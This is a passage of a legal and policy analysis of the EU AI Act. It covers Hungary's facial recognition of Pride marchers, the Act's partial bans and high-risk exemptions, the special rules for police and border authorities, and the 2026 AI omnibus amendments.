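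According to EDRi's legal analysis, the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences keeps a register of numerical templates made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the standard procedure, the police send the institute an image, and two experts must independently agree on a match. In the faster procedure for infractions, the police connect directly to the facial recognition system and upload a still image. The software returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them may be the suspect.

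EDRi argued that the Hungarian procedure amounts to live identification because officers can open infraction proceedings on the spot, they commonly film demonstrations, and the direct connection would let them identify a marcher during the march. The law does not require them to wait. The argument is convincing for any search that police carry out during a march. It is weaker as a claim about the Hungarian law as a whole, because Article 5 of the AI Act bans a use of the technology, and the same procedure also covers searches made a week later. EDRi acknowledged that its account of police practice rested partly on assumptions, and it had filed a freedom of information request to check them.

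The other legal question is whether identifying people for an infraction counts as law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences. EDRi said it does. Hungarian data protection law treats infraction proceedings as law enforcement, the fines are punitive, and European courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as how national law classifies it. Organising a banned assembly was also a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison.

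This reasoning is sound for live use, since identifying people at Pride is not one of the permitted purposes. But if attending a banned march counts as a criminal offence under the Act, it also counts as one under Article 26(10), which covers recordings, and the police could identify marchers from video the next day. They would not need authorisation for a first identification. The limit to serious crime that Parliament announced in 2023 would have prevented this.

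Brando Benifei's reaction to Orbán's plan for surveillance at Gay Pride shows how much that limit mattered. In *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* (Zsiros, 2025), he said the plan was illegal and that nobody may surveil peaceful protesters unless they are linked to serious crimes. This is broadly right for live cameras, but for recordings it matches the deal Benifei announced more closely than the final law.

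A Commission spokesperson was more careful, telling Zsiros that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used the software live or afterwards. According to Context, the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the Commission also said that identifying participants during or after Pride would breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). EDRi thought the relevant data protection law was the Law Enforcement Directive. Under either law, identifying people for peacefully attending a march would be very hard to justify, so marchers had a better argument under data protection law than under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which did not yet apply.

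Rights groups pressed the Commission to go further. Three days before the march, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition for a full ban on facial recognition in public spaces. The march went ahead despite the police ban, and the organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people attended. The threat of identification evidently did not prevent a large turnout, although the number of people it deterred is unknown. In November the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other groups told a United Nations expert that some organisers of banned events faced criminal investigations and that police could identify participants both almost live and afterwards.

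### Hungary after the change of government

Péter Magyar won the election of April 2026 and replaced Orbán in May. In early June, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, prosecutors dropped the charges over Pride events, including those against Budapest's mayor, according to Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026). The police did not ban that year's march on 27 June, but the law that had allowed them to ban it was still in force, Czene reported that day in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026). Magyar had said he was ready to amend the law if civil groups thought this necessary, and several groups then asked him to.

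On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, which had been the basis for banning Pride, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). A separate law gave police the power to use facial recognition for every infraction, and it is unclear whether parliament has repealed it. If it has not, police can still compare a jaywalker's face with the country's identity photographs, and Article 26(10) may not apply to their existing system until August 2030.

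## Partial bans and exemptions from the high-risk rules

The critics alleged "loopholes" well beyond the rules on facial recognition. Their fullest list is the joint scorecard of April 2024, which Aszódi wrote with ten others, including staff of EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International. They complained that several bans do not extend to police and border authorities, and that developers and public bodies can avoid parts of the high-risk rules.

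### Emotion recognition

In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban software that infers people's feelings or intentions from bodily signals. Its ban would have covered policing, border management, workplaces and education. The governments accepted it only for workplaces and education, as the Council's trilogue paper had proposed. The final ban, in Article 5, exempts systems meant for medical or safety reasons.

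In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives two examples of illegal systems: webcams and voice analysis that a call centre uses to track its employees' anger, and software that monitors the attention of students or teachers. The ban does not protect people who phone the call centre, because they do not work there. It also does not protect an asylum seeker whose face a border guard scans for signs of lying. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes "polygraphs or similar tools", so authorities may use them under conditions.

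Recital 44 gives two reasons for the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The software is unreliable because emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person, and employees and students have little power to refuse it. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to someone in a police interview or an asylum hearing.

In the governments' defence, the high-risk rules will require developers to test such tools for accuracy and allow for human oversight, and data protection law already restricts what police may do with bodily data. France warned the other ambassadors in November 2023 that companies might move away if the law restricted these technologies too much, but that is irrelevant to whether the software works. This is the hardest of the partial bans to justify by the Act's own reasoning.

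### Crime prediction

Parliament's 2023 text would have banned crime predictions based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. Article 5(1)(d) is narrower. It bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based "solely" on personality traits or on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The ban does not cover software that helps officers assess a person's involvement in a crime when they already have objective, verifiable facts linked to it.

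The Act bans police from using AI to score a 19-year-old as a likely burglar solely from his age, address, debts and friends. If a witness has seen him selling stolen phones, police may use software to help assess his part in that crime. Tools that combine profiling with other information fall between these cases. Annex III, which the legal-text site SpringLex reproduces, classes tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" through profiling as high-risk. Developers therefore have a reason to add some other input, and courts will have to decide how much that input must contribute before an assessment is no longer based "solely" on profiling.

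The ban mostly does not cover crime predictions about places. The European Commission reasons in its 2025 guidelines that a forecast of burglaries in a district does not assess any individual. It would treat the forecast differently if police used it to rate someone who lives there. Annex III does not list purely place-based forecasts either, so the high-risk rules probably do not apply to them.

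The distinction rests on the presumption of innocence, cited in Recital 42, under which the state should judge people on their actual behaviour. The recital gives the harmless-sounding example of customs officers using known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers hide drugs. But a forecast about a neighbourhood also affects its residents. If police have patrolled one district heavily for years, they will have recorded more offences there, and software trained on those records will send them back. The residents may then face more stops although nobody has scored them individually. Parliament's inclusion of location would have addressed this problem, but it would also have banned some uses that few people object to.

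### Sorting people by bodily features

Bertuzzi described a strong clash over the ban on biometric categorisation. It forbids systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a social media platform that sorts people by their assumed sexual orientation. Parliament's 2023 list had also included gender and citizenship status.

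The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education settings but allows it for police and migration authorities. The ban on biometric categorisation applies in every setting, with no general exemption for border authorities. The scorecard by Aszódi and her co-authors is misleading because it says the Act prohibits both practices "in the workplace and in education settings" but allows both for police and migration authorities.

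The last clause of the ban in *Article 5* exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read on its own, the phrase about law enforcement could let police sort a crowd by presumed religion. A narrower reading is more convincing, partly because Recital 30 mentions sorting images by hair or eye colour, which police might do to find a red-haired suspect in a photo archive. Parliament had also refused the governments' request to allow sorting by sensitive traits directly linked to a crime or threat. The broad reading would give the governments more than they had requested, because it would not require that link. Still, the drafters could have written the narrower rule plainly, and no court has yet settled the question.

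### How a developer can leave the high-risk category

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system on the Annex III list as high-risk. The final law adds a filter in Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The developer can rely on this if the system is meant to do one of four things:

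- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A developer that considers its system exempt must document its reasoning before selling the system, show it to the authorities on request, and enter the system in the EU database. Authorities can fine a developer if they find that it misclassified a system to escape the rules.

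Software for handling job applications is on the high-risk list, but some products are exempt, depending on what they do. If the software only files applications by vacancy and flags duplicates, it performs a narrow procedural task, so the company that makes it writes down its assessment, registers the product and has none of the high-risk duties. If the software also gives each applicant a score out of 100, it can't be exempt, because scoring people's suitability is profiling. If it condenses each CV into five lines, the company could call this preparatory work, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries relies on the software's choice of what to leave out, and a summary that describes someone as a weak communicator is arguably profiling too. The company makes this judgement itself, and no authority has to agree before the product goes on sale.

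Aszódi and her co-authors called the result "a self-regulatory exercise" and blamed heavy lobbying by industry. During the negotiations, Euractiv reported in October 2023 that Parliament's legal service also objected to leaving the classification to developers and thought the filter would make the law less certain.

Parliament had accepted a stricter filter in June 2023. Under that version, a developer who thought a listed system posed no significant risk would have had to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object. Parliament had therefore already given up the principle that every listed system is high-risk, and the negotiators then gave up the regulator's early check. Some filter is easy to defend, since it makes little sense to require risk management and technical documentation for a program that finds duplicate files. Most developers of high-risk systems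 also check their own compliance, but they have at least accepted that the rules apply, whereas a developer who wrongly uses the filter may never come to a regulator's attention.

### Special rules for police and border authorities

The public database is supposed to expose such mistakes. Developers must register high-risk systems in it, and so must public authorities that use them. But for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the European Commission's *Article 49* puts the entries in the same non-public section as live facial recognition systems. Journalists, researchers and the people affected therefore cannot use the database to find out whether an authority uses such a system.

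The secret entries also leave out the description of the data a system uses and how it works, as well as the authority's summaries of its impact assessments on fundamental rights and data protection. For a system that a developer has removed from the high-risk category, they leave out which of the four conditions the developer relied on. Article 49 does seem to require developers to register such systems when they are used in policing and migration, although according to the scorecard they need not. But an entry without the reason for the exemption is of little use for checking it, so a suspicious supervisor has to ask for the developer's file.

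Police have good grounds to keep some details secret, because a fraudster who knows what patterns a tool looks for can avoid them. There seems to be less reason to hide the fact that a force has bought a tool for assessing evidence. The drafters could have made the name and purpose of each system public and withheld the rest. They did not think secrecy necessary throughout criminal justice, since they kept tools for judges in the public section.

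A second concession lets EU or national law waive the two-person check on facial recognition matches in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A small border post might need a waiver if only one trained officer is on duty at night. But a general waiver for a whole police force would be difficult to justify, because Recital 73 already limits the extra work. The person operating the system can be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically.

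The scorecard's claim that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration is somewhat too strong. The ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV also applies to border authorities. The groups' criticism of the high-risk list is better supported, since the list omits fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration. They also point out that AI in the EU's large migration and border databases, such as the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac, need not comply until the end of 2030.

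Parliament's 2023 text extended the law to EU companies that sold prohibited systems abroad. The final Act does not, so a European company may sell emotion recognition software to a foreign employer that it could not sell to an employer in the EU. EU export controls require licences for some surveillance technology, but they do not reproduce the list of prohibited practices in Article 5.

### The gains that the groups counted

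The scorecard also lists successes, some of which the coalition credits to its own lobbying. The original proposal placed transparency duties only on developers, and the groups persuaded lawmakers to extend them to public authorities that use high-risk systems. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accessible to people with disabilities, and developers of large general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. The coalition called even the partial bans "an important signal" that the EU would draw red lines.

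The fundamental rights impact assessment was another success for rights groups. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must describe who may be harmed and what they will do about it. Aszódi and her co-authors doubted that the assessment would prevent much harm. The Act requires these users to list risks, but it doesn't expressly require them to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. Late in the talks, negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups. A welfare office could therefore accurately describe the risks of a harmful system and still use it, unless another law stopped it.

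People can complain to a market surveillance authority, and they have a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The coalition regretted that public interest organisations could not complain themselves. But Article 85 allows complaints from "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement, and an organisation such as EDRi is a legal person, so the scorecard seems too harsh on this point. The right to an explanation is less secure because it applies only to high-risk systems. A developer who uses the filter therefore also removes that right from the people its product affects.

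### The AI omnibus

Most of these gains had not taken effect when the EU amended the Act. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025 as part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, and negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. Only 49 members had abstained on the Act itself in March 2024. The Council approved the omnibus on 29 June.

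The postponement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 covers the high-risk rules for all the uses listed in Annex III, which include policing, migration, employment and education. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include the impact assessments.

The omnibus also strengthened Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has banned "nudifier" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The text in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, also bars a company from marketing a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. In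 Parliament's statement on the deal, Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate.

Developers who exempt a system under the filter must still register it, but they now have to supply less information, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) by the British law firm Lewis Silkin. The Commission's proposal, published by the Austrian Parliament, would have removed the registration requirement on the ground that these systems did only narrow or procedural tasks. That reasoning assumes that developers classify their systems correctly, which the register is meant to check.

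The earlier version of the annex required a short summary of why the developer considered the system not to be high-risk, and a list of the countries where it was on sale. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows that the omnibus deleted both. The maker of the CV summariser would still have to state publicly that it relies on the condition for preparatory tasks, but a rejected applicant could no longer read why the maker thinks the condition applies. Authorities can still demand the full assessment.

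All four groups that criticised the December 2023 deal signed a joint analysis of the omnibus. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* describes the package as a "rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". The groups welcomed the decision to keep registration but objected to the delay, the reduced detail in register entries and the lack of a proper impact assessment for the omnibus. They also warned that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent for companies to treat the implementation period as a second chance to weaken laws they dislike.

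The institutions defended the changes mainly on practical grounds. In the omnibus's preamble, the European Parliament and Council wrote that delays to standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, spoke for the Council in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. She said the law would bring greater legal certainty and make Europe more competitive.

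Late standards are a fair reason to postpone duties such as accuracy testing, because a small company can hardly prove that it meets an undefined benchmark. But a public authority could write an impact assessment without the standards, so their lateness is a poor reason to postpone that duty. The institutions also caused part of the delay. The Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation only in May. The postponement means people lose sixteen months of safeguards they would have had under the original law.

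Some of the groups' other objections are weaker. They feared that moving machinery out of the Act's direct reach would leave workers exposed to AI that sets their pace or monitors them. But the Commission must write equivalent health and safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, and software that evaluates workers or assigns tasks by their behaviour remains on the Annex III list wherever it runs. The groups also criticised a wider permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias. The omnibus allows this only where strictly necessary and where other data would not work, and developers must delete the data afterwards. It is hard to tell whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it, though the groups are right that each such permission puts more sensitive data into circulation.

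Some scholars think the high-risk rules are too demanding even with more time. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act relies on fixed categories, with little empirical evidence and without weighing a system's benefits against its risks. On this view the filter is a necessary correction, because a list drawn up in advance will always include some harmless products. But Ebers's criticism is a reason to revise the categories, and the omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems without changing the list.
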